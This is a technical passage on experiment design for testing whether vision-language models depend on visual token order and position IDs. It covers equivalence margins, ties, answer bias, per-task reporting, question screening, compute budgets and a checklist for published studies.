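Two of Rahman's results for Molmo2-4B show why the interval matters more than the drop. When the frames were reversed but each kept its own position ID, the model lost 0 points on TVBench's 437 action-sequence questions (95 percent interval −1 to 2) and 1 point on its 148 object-counting questions (−5 to 6). With a margin of 3 points, only the action-sequence result would support a claim of no important effect.

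Cui and colleagues used a band of 5 points to check whether swapping the order of the answer options affected their main results. For the two Qwen2.5-VL models, 11 of 12 measurements changed by no more than 5 points. But Cui and colleagues compared only the estimates with the band, not the 95 percent intervals. Just 4 of the 12 intervals lie entirely inside the band, so the data don't establish equivalence for the other eight measurements.

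An experiment with an inconclusive result usually needs more questions. With the flip rate from the worked example and no true drop, it would need about 2,400 questions for an 80 percent chance that its interval falls inside the 2-point margin. If the measured drop stayed at 1.1 points, it would need about 3,560. Extra permutations of the same 650 questions help less, because they don't reduce $\sigma_a^2/n$.

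### Ties and favourite answers

Some answers change because of how the software picks an option. The bf16 format, for instance, can store only multiples of 0.125 between 16 and 32, so two slightly different logits can round to the same value. The code then needs a rule for choosing between them.

In Cui and colleagues' main runs, ties went to the first option. Across all conditions, ties occurred in 1.9 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's CV-Bench results and 6.1 percent of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's. The first option on CV-Bench is always "left" or "above", so every tie added one of those answers.

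Ties can account for much of a low flip rate. If 6.1 percent of the raster-order answers were ties and a shuffle broke each one at random, about 3 percent of all answers would change. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's order-only mirrors changed only 2.3 to 3.7 percent of its left–right answers. For the ID-only width mirror, Cui and colleagues recalculated the flip rate without ties among questions answered correctly on both the original and the flipped image. Each of the two Qwen2.5-VL models had one changed answer in this group, and both changes disappeared when ties were excluded.

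Scoring in 32-bit precision prevents nearly all of these ties, and none occurred in Cui and colleagues' 32-bit runs. If 32-bit scoring takes too much memory, the experimenter can report the results with and without tied questions.

A model may also favour one answer regardless of the image. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered "left" to 71.0 percent of the left–right questions, although "left" was correct for 47.8 percent. Its accuracy was 73.1 percent. These figures imply that it got 176 of the 183 "left" questions right (96 percent) but 104 of the 200 "right" questions (52 percent).

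The model therefore did little better than chance on the "right" questions even before any edit. If a shuffle made it answer "left" more often, it could gain a few points on the "left" questions and lose them on the "right" ones, and overall accuracy would barely change. Experimenters can detect this by reporting how often the model gives each answer in each condition, and by splitting the flip rate by original answer. When Cui and colleagues mirrored the encoder's column numbers, all of this model's "right" answers changed but only 62.2 percent of its "left" answers did, again among questions it had answered correctly on both versions of the image. In the 7B model the figures were 97.7 and 92.8 percent.

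An imbalance like this could come from the word "left" or from its position as the first option. Wei, Liao and colleagues found in *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?* that the predictions of fourteen vision-language models were sensitive to the order of the choices. Cui and colleagues tested the two explanations by listing "right" first. The 3B model still changed a smaller share of its "left" answers (68.7 percent) than of its "right" answers (100 percent), so in this case the preference follows the word, not its position.

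Option order mattered more for up–down questions. Mirroring the encoder's row numbers changed 45.5 percent of the 3B model's answers with the original option order and 58.9 percent with the options swapped. This difference is a good reason to run every condition with both option orders and average the two results for each question. Within each comparison, the raster-order and shuffled runs should list the options in the same order, and an answer should count as flipped only if the chosen content changes, not just its letter.

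## Choosing tasks and reporting them one by one

A benchmark's average loss is the sum of the losses on its tasks, each weighted by its share $w_t$ of the questions:

$$\Delta = \sum_t w_t\,\Delta_t .$$

Suppose nine in ten questions are only about what an image contains, and the tenth is about where something is. If shuffling the visual tokens doesn't change the score on the content questions but lowers the score on the location questions by 30 points, the average falls by 3 points, which most readers would call a small effect.

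Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they permuted the visual tokens' position IDs in LLaVA-OneVision. Accuracy fell by 14.09 points on COCO-QA's spatial questions, 0.98 on What'sUp and 0.06 on VG Attribution, which has no spatial content. The mean loss of 5 points is not close to any of these results, and it hides the large gap between the two spatial benchmarks, which needs its own explanation.

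An average can also hide opposite changes in accuracy on different tasks. LLaVA-1.5 lost 0.33 points on CV-Bench 2D, which has 650 questions about relative position and 788 about counting. If every question has equal weight and counting accuracy stayed the same, accuracy on the position questions fell by only about 0.7 points. But a 5-point loss on position would give the same average if counting had improved by 3.5 points. Qi and colleagues report only the combined score, so readers can't rule this out.

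### What a question requires

Some benchmarks are already divided into parts. *Is A Picture Worth A Thousand Words?* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2024) introduces SpatialEval, which has tasks on maps, mazes, grids and photographs. In its Spatial-Grid task, the model must either name the animal in a given cell of a 5 × 5 grid or count the rabbits in the grid. The Spatial-Grid average therefore mixes location with counting, so it's better to sort questions by what they require than by the benchmark they come from.

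| The answer requires | Example | Possible source | What a loss after shuffling suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image | A science question without a picture | Text-only exams | The edit disrupts the model in general |
| A set of objects | Is there a dog? | POPE | The model recognises objects less well |
| Relative location | Is the cup left of the plate? | CV-Bench Relation, What'sUp | Lost layout, or disruption |
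| Absolute location | Which animal is in the top-left cell? | Spatial-Grid, 2DS | Lost layout, or disruption |
| Counting | How many chairs are there? | CV-Bench Count | Objects break up or merge |
| Reading text | Which word is on the sign? | Printed words, ChartQA | Letters or labels lose their order |
| Coordinates | Draw a box around the person on the left | RefCOCO | Lost layout, with an error measurable in pixels |

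Questions that need no image, or only require knowing which objects are in it, are worth including even though the experimenter expects no drop in accuracy on them. If accuracy drops there too, a drop on the location questions is no longer good evidence that layout is the cause.

The categories describe what a question seems to require, but a model may need less to answer it. *Seeing without Looking* blacked out the exact pixels of an object and asked whether the object was there. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 still answered "yes" 87 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the intact pictures. On MME, the same edit lowered the rate from 74 to 48 percent. A model can therefore answer many POPE questions from the rest of the scene, without seeing the object.

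Questions about relative location allow a similar shortcut. If the cup is in the left half of the picture, "left" is usually the right answer, wherever the plate is. Cui and colleagues repeated their CV-Bench questions with the two objects swapped, which should reverse the answer. In 64 to 93 percent of the cases where a model had been wrong, it gave the same relation both times. It may have answered from one object's absolute location, failed to find the objects or been biased toward one word. Pairs on the same side of the midline help detect the shortcut, because an answer based on one object's half of the picture stays the same when the objects are swapped.

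### Which video questions need order

Rahman gives the clearest example of task-by-task reporting. TempCompass has five kinds of questions, which Rahman calls aspects, and each model answered them with increasing amounts of information:

1. Blank frames, with only the timestamps left
2. One frame, repeated
3. The full video

Blank frames give the floor. The step from one frame to the full video is the *multi-frame gain*, and a separate run with shuffled frames gives the *order gain*:

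$$\text{multi-frame gain} = A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{single}}, \qquad \text{order gain} = A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{shuffled}}.$$

The table averages three Molmo2 models and two Qwen3-VL models.

| Aspect | Molmo2, multi-frame gain | Molmo2, order gain | Qwen3-VL, multi-frame gain | Qwen3-VL, order gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute change | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Event order | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
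| Direction | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Speed | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Action | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Overall | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Shuffling the frames lowers the score by 0.37 on questions about changing attributes and by 0.01 on questions about actions. The overall drop of 0.15 to 0.17 therefore depends heavily on the mix of questions, and would be much smaller if more of them were about actions.

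The separate runs explain why the action questions are so insensitive to order. Molmo2-4B scored 0.497 with blank frames, while guessing would give about 0.29, so the wording alone reveals a good deal about the answers. One frame raised the score to 0.908 and the full video raised it to 0.967, which left very little room for order to improve it.

Rahman concludes that speed questions need several frames but not their order. This conclusion fits Qwen3-VL, which loses 0.01 of a 0.11 gain. It fits Molmo2 less well, because Molmo2's loss of 0.05 is nearly half of what the extra frames added, and all three Molmo2 models lost between 0.04 and 0.06.

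On event-order questions, shuffling the frames lowers the score by more than the extra frames raised it. Rahman's single-frame test used the first frame, which can reveal which event came first, and shuffling the video removes that clue. The single-frame score is therefore too high on these questions, which makes the multi-frame gain too low.

A task's name is a poor guide to whether the task depends on order. Rahman doesn't classify TVBench's object-counting questions as temporal, yet shuffling lowered Molmo2-4B's score on them from 0.757 to 0.338. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell only from 0.392 to 0.351, but it had little room to fall, since guessing gives 0.25.

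### The same steps for a single image

For a still image, the floor is the score with the image content removed, and the top score comes from the intact image. The middle step should show the right objects without the arrangement the question asks about. *Visual Credit Audit for Multimodal Spatial Reasoning* (2026) does this with synthetic images. For a left–right question, it places one object directly above the other and keeps their shapes and sizes.

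Neither "left" nor "right" is correct for this neutral image, so accuracy is no use. The comparison instead uses the model's preference $m$ for one direction over the other:

$$\Delta_N = d\,\bigl[m(I_{\text{arranged}}) - m(I_{\text{neutral}})\bigr],$$

where $d$ is 1 or −1 depending on which direction is correct. A positive value means that the arrangement moved the model towards the right answer, beyond the effect of seeing the two objects. In 97.8 percent of the comparisons, merely seeing the objects couldn't explain the model's preference, although LLaVA contributed only eight of the 682 decisions.

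The next step is to shuffle the tokens for the same questions. A still-image question can depend heavily on how the objects are arranged even when shuffling the tokens has almost no effect. This combination supports the idea that location information comes from the encoder's position code.

### Screening individual questions

Even within one task, some questions don't test what the experimenter wants. To remove them, Rahman kept only questions that a model answered correctly from the full video but not from one frame. Cui and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly on both the original and the flipped image. A model that always says "left" fails the flipped-image test because one of its two answers must be wrong.

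On two-option questions, a model that guesses has a 25 percent chance of passing either rule. On four-option questions, it has a 6 percent chance of passing the flipped-image rule and a 19 percent chance of passing the single-frame rule.

The flipped-image rule left Cui and colleagues with very different sets of questions for different models.

| Model | CV-Bench left–right (of 383) | CV-Bench up–down (of 267) | What'sUp left–right (of 206) | What'sUp up–down (of 206) |
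|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 186 | 88 | 192 | 105 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 327 | 173 | 154 | 99 |
| InternVL3-2B | 244 | 96 | 196 | 68 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 344 | 196 | 203 | not run |

With 88 questions, an observed flip rate of 45.5 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval from 35 to 56 percent. Each model's flip rate is also computed on a different set of questions, those the model passed, so a difference between two models' rates may come from the questions. Repeating the comparison on only the questions that every model passed removes this problem but shrinks the sample further.

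Screening can also change the mix of questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) pruned VSI-Bench, a benchmark of spatial questions about videos, of questions a model could answer without visual input. The gap between scores with and without vision widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same share of questions at random left the gap at 12.4, so the choice of questions caused the change. But the pruning removed 85.7 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2.3 percent of the easy ones. Anyone who screens questions should report the mix before and after, and the results of removing the same number at random.

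The most serious problem is that screening selects for the outcome. The intact score on the screened set is 100 percent by definition, so a disturbance can only lower it. Rahman's results show how much luck can affect which questions pass the screen. On TVBench's temporal tasks, Qwen3-VL-4B answered 355 questions correctly from the full video but not from the first frame. Given a middle frame instead, it answered 41 percent of them correctly. Molmo2-4B answered 18 percent of its 396 such questions correctly from a middle frame.

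Accuracy then rose steadily as Rahman added frames, reaching 87 and 80 percent with eight. On the remaining questions it stayed roughly flat from the middle frame onwards. This is good evidence that many of the selected questions need several frames, although the selection fixed the final score at 100 percent. But Qwen3-VL-4B must have failed many of the other selected questions by chance or because the first frame happened to be unhelpful.

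One remedy is to select the questions using a different model's answers. Rahman did this for the test in which the frames run backwards but keep their forward position IDs, using Molmo2's answers to select questions for Qwen3-VL and vice versa. The table shows how far the reversed answer led the forward answer, in percentage points, on questions about changing attributes.

| Model tested | Questions chosen by its own answers | Questions chosen by the other family's answers |
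|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1 (71 questions) | 6 (67 questions) |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24 (76 questions) | 32 (59 questions) |
| Molmo2-4B | −100 (67 questions) | −99 (71 questions) |
| Molmo2-8B | −98 (59 questions) | −99 (76 questions) |

The contrast between the families remains, so it doesn't depend on selecting questions separately for each model. For Qwen3-VL-4B, the interval still runs from −18 to 30, so the check doesn't show which answer the model prefers. The 8B model's interval, 8 to 54, excludes zero.

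This check can add noise to the result, because a question that suits one model may be too hard for the other even when the video is intact. Rahman found that the effects shrank for this reason on questions about direction. When only one model is available, the experimenter can select questions with the answer options in one order and run the shuffle with them in the other order. This removes some of the luck from the selection, but not a model's lasting preference for a particular word.

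### Benchmarks that isolate location

Location questions are most useful when neither the wording nor the objects suggest the answer. *Readout Blindness* (2026) sorts several existing question sets by this criterion. It classes the 3,918 left–right questions of VG-Relation, drawn from photographs, as balanced between directions, but the 800 vertical questions from the same source as biased by prior expectations. This makes sense, since a hat is usually above a shoe but can be on either side of it.

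| Benchmark | Questions | Main advantage | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench Relation | 383 left–right, 267 up–down | Ordinary photographs, separate axes | Two options in a fixed order |
| What'sUp, set A | 206 left–right, 206 up–down | The same objects in every arrangement, four options | The vertical questions ask about "on" and "under" |
| 2DS | 3,000 about 500 images | Coloured shapes in random positions | Very simple scenes |

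In What'sUp, "on" and "under" also describe physical support. A mug resting on a table touches it, and that contact may be visible in the tokens whatever their order. *SEER* (2026), a method for classifying spatial relations, uses bounding-box positions as one kind of evidence for "left" and "right". It doesn't use them for "above", "below" or "on", because vertical distance alone doesn't reliably identify "on".

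When Cui and colleagues flipped What'sUp images vertically, 28 to 50 percent of the up–down answers stayed the same, compared with 0 to 4 percent of the left–right answers after a horizontal flip. Some models may have recognised an upside-down table and still called the mug "on" it. If shuffling affects up–down questions less than left–right questions, the reason could be either the vertical axis or the support relation, because the benchmark changes both at once.

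CV-Bench's up–down questions avoid the words "on" and "under", but some vertical arrangements are still much more likely than others in ordinary photographs. Synthetic shapes are the safest choice for this axis. 2DS uses the same objects in many random positions, so knowing what is in the picture gives no clue to where it is. Reports of LLaVA-1.5's sharp loss on 2DS should separate absolute from relative location, because the model's relative-location score was so low with token order intact that it could fall much less.

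Depth questions need similar care because distant objects tend to appear higher in a photograph. In CV-Bench's depth questions, excluding ambiguous cases, the higher object is the farther one 84.9 percent of the time. *Why Far Looks Up* (2026) breaks this link with SpatialTunnel, a synthetic tunnel in which two objects move around the walls while their distances from the camera stay fixed. If a shuffle changes depth answers in ordinary photographs but not in the tunnel, the model was probably using height to judge depth.

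Even a well-designed task is uninformative if the model can't do it. In Zhang and colleagues' test of azimuth transfer, which asks for an object's direction from another viewpoint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.25 percent on four-option questions, where guessing would score about 25 percent. Permuting all the visual position IDs raised the score to 33.78 percent, but with a baseline so close to chance, this doesn't show that scrambling positions helps the model. Wang and colleagues found that most vision-language models were also close to guessing on their map and maze tasks, so researchers should run a pilot with intact images before shuffling anything.

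### A results table

The table below shows one way to present the main results, using invented figures for one model. Each task has its own floor, and each perturbation has its own row. "Loss" is in percentage points, with a 90 percent interval.

| Task (questions) | Intact | Floor | Perturbation | Score | Loss (interval) | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No image needed (400) | 54.0 | 54.0 | Order-and-ID | 53.5 | 0.5 (−0.8 to 1.8) | 2.5% |
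| Object presence (1,000) | 87.0 | 50.0 | Order-and-ID | 86.6 | 0.4 (−0.6 to 1.4) | 4.0% |
| Left–right (383) | 78.3 | 50.1 | Order-and-ID | 67.9 | 10.4 (6.7 to 14.2) | 20.9% |
| | | | Order-only | 77.3 | 1.0 (−1.1 to 3.1) | 6.3% |
| | | | ID-only | 70.0 | 8.4 (4.9 to 11.8) | 17.8% |

If all 1,783 questions were pooled, changing both the order and the IDs would lower the score by 2.6 points. The separate rows show that nearly all of this loss comes from the left–right questions, and that changing the IDs alone produces most of the loss on those questions. A complete table would also give the order-only and ID-only results for the other two tasks. Scores on screened questions belong in additional rows beside the full-set scores, with the number of questions left after screening.

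For yes-or-no tasks, the average change in the model's margin, $\log p(\text{yes})-\log p(\text{no})$, is also worth reporting. *Seeing without Looking* found that removing the object the question was about often reduced this margin without changing the answer. A shuffle could weaken a model's support for its answers in the same way, with little change in accuracy and a low flip rate.

Testing more tasks also raises the chance of a false alarm. With seven independent tasks and a 5 percent error rate for each, the chance of at least one spurious loss is $1-0.95^7$, or about 30 percent. With three perturbations per task, it rises to 66 percent. Before running anything, the experimenter should name the one or two comparisons that will decide the question, and either correct the others for multiple testing or label them exploratory.

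## A full design, its cost and how to read its results

The design below tests one open model, InternVL3-8B, on the 650 relation questions of CV-Bench. The model suits this test because its accuracy is high enough for a shuffle to cause a large drop, and because permuting its one-dimensional position IDs does rotate the vectors. Cui and colleagues measured its accuracy at 93.2 percent on the 383 left–right questions and 89.5 percent on the 267 up–down questions. With a single tile, it receives 256 visual tokens in a 16 × 16 grid. Cui and colleagues ran ID-only mirrors on this model but no order-only condition, so much of the outcome is still unknown.

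LLaVA-1.5 is the obvious alternative, but its low score on CV-Bench 2D makes it a risky choice without a pilot on the relation questions.

### The 74 passes

A pass is one run through all 650 questions.

| Group | Conditions | Passes |
|---|---|---|
| References | Intact, intact rerun, no image, blank image, mean token | 5 |
| Graded shuffles | 4 × 4 windows, whole columns, whole rows, full shuffle; five seeds; order-and-ID, order-only and ID-only | 60 |
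| Deterministic reorderings | Width mirror, height mirror, column by column; the same three treatments | 9 |
| Total | | 74 |

That makes 74 × 650 = 48,100 forward runs. Each image gets a new permutation for each seed, and all three treatments use that same permutation. The experimenter assigns each question one option order at random and keeps it throughout. Running both orders would double the count to 96,200.

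The model only has to score two option letters, so it generates no text. At half a second per run, the whole experiment takes 6.7 hours, and at one second it takes 13.4. These speeds are assumptions, which timing a few dozen runs first would check. The hardware can be modest, since Rahman ran every experiment on one consumer graphics card, an RTX 4090, and Cui and colleagues used a single 32 GB GPU.

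Encoding each image once and saving its tokens avoids rerunning the encoder. The saved tokens for all 650 images take up about 1.2 GB. The model's weights need roughly 16 GB in 16-bit precision. Computing only the final scores of the two letters in 32-bit precision prevents most ties without doubling the memory needed for the weights.

Before the 74 passes, a pilot checks the shuffling code and tests the mean token on a few hundred text-only questions. It also runs every image flipped horizontally and vertically (1,300 runs) as the reference for the mirror conditions. Finally, it compares the letter scores with generated answers. Cui and colleagues did this on 30 questions for models fine-tuned to write out their reasoning, and required at least 80 percent agreement.

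### What to write down before the run

The outcome depends on two comparisons, and everything else is exploratory. Both comparisons use left–right questions and change order and IDs together. The first is the loss under the full shuffle. The second is the share of answers that the width mirror changes, minus the share that the height mirror changes.

A margin of 3 points is reasonable for both. If the floor is near 50 percent, the image is worth about 43 points to this model, and 3 points are 7 percent of that. Whether 650 questions can support such a margin depends on the flip rate $f$. With $n$ questions, one permutation each and no true loss, the smallest margin that the experiment has an 80 percent chance of meeting is about

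$$m = 2.93\sqrt{f/n}.$$

If 2 percent of the left–right answers change, $m$ is 2.1 points, which is good enough. If up–down answers change as often as Qwen2.5-VL-3B's did under the order-only height mirror (16.9 percent of the time), $m$ is 7.4 points, and a 3-point margin would need about 1,600 questions. Averaging five seeds helps somewhat, but the experimenter probably still won't be able to firmly claim "no effect" for up–down questions.

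The predictions should also be specific to each route:

- If left and right come from the encoder position code, no mirror should change more than a few percent of the answers.
- If they come from the position IDs, the width mirror should reverse answers in the order-and-ID and ID-only conditions, and leave them alone in the order-only condition.
- If they come from token order, it should reverse them in the order-and-ID and order-only conditions, and leave them alone in the ID-only condition.

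Cui and colleagues' test of InternVL3-8B already provides some evidence against the second prediction. The ID-only width mirror changed 1.2 percent of the left–right answers that had been correct on both the original and the flipped image.

The plan should also fix the screening rule and the treatment of ties. Cui and colleagues chose that subset of questions as their main measure only after the main runs. They disclose this, but a reader can't know how many other measures would have given less clear results.

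If the pilot uses part of the benchmark to make decisions, the benchmark should be split by image. Cui and colleagues split CV-Bench's depth questions by question number, and 45 of the 314 held-out questions shared source images with the other half.

Separating column shuffles that keep two objects in order from those that reverse them requires knowing in advance where the objects are. Many of the questions Cui and colleagues used come from COCO photographs, whose annotations let them locate both objects in 347 of the 650 questions.

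### What to drop when compute is short

Each row of the table keeps the cuts above it, except that the last row is a separate minimum design.

| Cut | Passes | Forward runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 48,100 |
| Three seeds instead of five | 50 | 32,500 |
| Windows, columns and rows with order and IDs together only | 32 | 20,800 |
| One seed for windows, columns and rows | 26 | 16,900 |
| No-image and blank-image baselines | 24 | 15,600 |
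| Minimum design | 6 | 3,900 |

Seeds can be cut first because every image already has its own permutation, so the chance effects of any one permutation largely average out. The intermediate shuffles can be cut before the mirrors because they show the scale at which order matters, which is a secondary question until there is evidence that order matters at all.

The minimum design has an intact run, its rerun, the mean token, one full shuffle and the two mirrors, with order and IDs always moving together. It can show whether a loss is directional, but not whether the IDs or the token order caused it.

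Dropping questions is a bad way to save compute. Halving the number of questions widens every confidence interval by about 40 percent, and the up–down set is already too small.

It also helps to run the passes in the reverse of this order, starting with the minimum design. If the machine fails or the budget runs out, the completed runs still form a usable experiment.

### Which result allows which conclusion

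| Result | Conclusion it allows |
|---|---|
| The rerun differs from the intact run | None yet. Find the source of the noise first |
| No drop, floor near the intact score | The questions barely need the image, so they can't test order |
| No drop, low floor, few changed answers, interval inside the margin | The model can answer these questions without the usual order and IDs |
| No drop, low floor, many changed answers | The shuffle affects the answers, but gains and losses cancel |
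| A drop only when IDs move | The answers depend on the position IDs |
| A drop only when tokens change seats | The answers depend on which tokens can attend to which |
| Left–right accuracy falls as much with whole rows moved as with a full shuffle | Lost column order isn't the cause |
| A drop under the full shuffle, none under the mirrors | The model needs neighbouring tokens to stay together, or fails on disorder. It doesn't read direction from order or IDs |
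| Equal drops for directional and non-directional permutations | The loss is disruption, with no evidence that order gives direction |
| Answers move to the predicted opposite, far more often than under the off-axis mirror | The model takes direction from whatever the mirror moved |
| A score below the floor | The edit misleads or breaks the model |

All of these conclusions apply to a model whose encoder position code is intact.

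The contrast Rahman found between Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL is a real example of a drop that appears only, or mainly, in one treatment. The table gives both models' accuracy on TempCompass questions about changing attributes.

| Model | Original | Frames reversed, each with its own IDs | Frames in order, IDs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-4B | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.312 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.944 | 0.576 | 0.868 |

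Either condition alone would have made one of the two models look almost indifferent to order.

The blank-image pass is useful for individual questions as well as for the floor. Cui and colleagues counted the answers that stayed the same under the encoder's mirror and also matched the model's answer to a blank gray image. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 53.0 percent of the left–right answers met both conditions. A token shuffle that leaves such an answer unchanged is very weak evidence about order, because the model gives the same answer without the picture.

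### Two invented results with the same average drop

The figures below are invented. Both models were tested with the full design, and both lost 6.0 points under the full shuffle, averaged over all 650 questions. The mirrors, the column-by-column reading and the column shuffles all change order and IDs together.

| Invented result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact accuracy | 91.0% | 91.0% |
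| Floor with the mean token | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| Full shuffle, order-and-ID: loss in points | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Full shuffle, order-only: loss in points | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| Full shuffle, ID-only: loss in points | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| Width mirror: left–right answers changed | 49 of 383 | 22 of 383 |
| Height mirror: left–right answers changed | 8 of 383 | 21 of 383 |
| Column by column: left–right answers changed | 27 of 383 | 23 of 383 |
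| Whole columns shuffled, objects' order kept: left–right answers changed | 2.3% | 5.8% |
| Whole columns shuffled, objects' order reversed: left–right answers changed | 12.6% | 6.1% |

Model A takes some of its left–right information from the position IDs. The width mirror changes answers 10.7 percentage points more often than the height mirror (90 percent interval 7.8 to 13.6), and column shuffles matter mainly when they reverse the two objects. Moving only the IDs causes almost all of the loss. The intermediate effect of column-by-column reading is also consistent with this, because exchanging rows and columns should reverse the objects' horizontal order in only about half of the pictures.

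In Model B, every rearrangement changes about 6 percent of the left–right answers, however it affects left and right. The two mirrors differ by 0.3 points (−1.8 to 2.3), and the whole range is within the 3-point margin set beforehand. The model loses accuracy because the input is disordered, and any use it makes of order or IDs to tell left from right is too small to matter by that standard.

Measuring the floor wouldn't have been enough to distinguish these models, because the image adds 40 points to each model's score and each loses 15 percent of that gain. The first three rows alone would lead to the same conclusion about both.

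### A checklist for published experiments

The right-hand column applies the checklist to the LLaVA-1.5 test by Qi and colleagues, as they described it in the first version of their paper, from March 2025.

| Question | LLaVA-1.5 test, first version |
|---|---|
| Where did the shuffle happen? | Reported: after the projector, before the language model |
| Did anyone verify that it reached the language model? | No check reported |
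| Did the position IDs move with the tokens? | Not stated. The usual code would make it an order-and-ID change |
| What is the score without image content? | Omitted |
| Are there milder shuffles or mirrors? | No, only a full random permutation |
| How many permutations, and were they shared across images? | Not stated |
| Are there intervals and flip rates? | Omitted |
| Did the authors set a margin for "small" in advance? | None reported |
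| Are the tasks reported separately? | Four benchmarks are, but CV-Bench 2D combines counting with relative position |
| Does any task make location essential? | The paper contains one, 2DS, but gives no shuffled score for it |
| Could unfamiliar input explain a drop? | Not tested, which matters mainly for GQA |

The lack of a test for unfamiliar input hardly matters for POPE, where the loss was 0.2 points, but the lack of confidence intervals is a bigger problem there. Qi and colleagues list the unmodified model's GQA score as 61.36 in one table and 61.46 in another. This 0.1-point difference may come from a typing error or a second run, but it is half the size of the POPE loss.

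Omitting the 2DS score weakened the conclusion most, given the sharp loss that the later version reports. Qi and colleagues were already using 2DS to test their proposed improvements to the model, and testing its 3,000 questions with shuffled tokens would have taken only 3,000 more forward passes.
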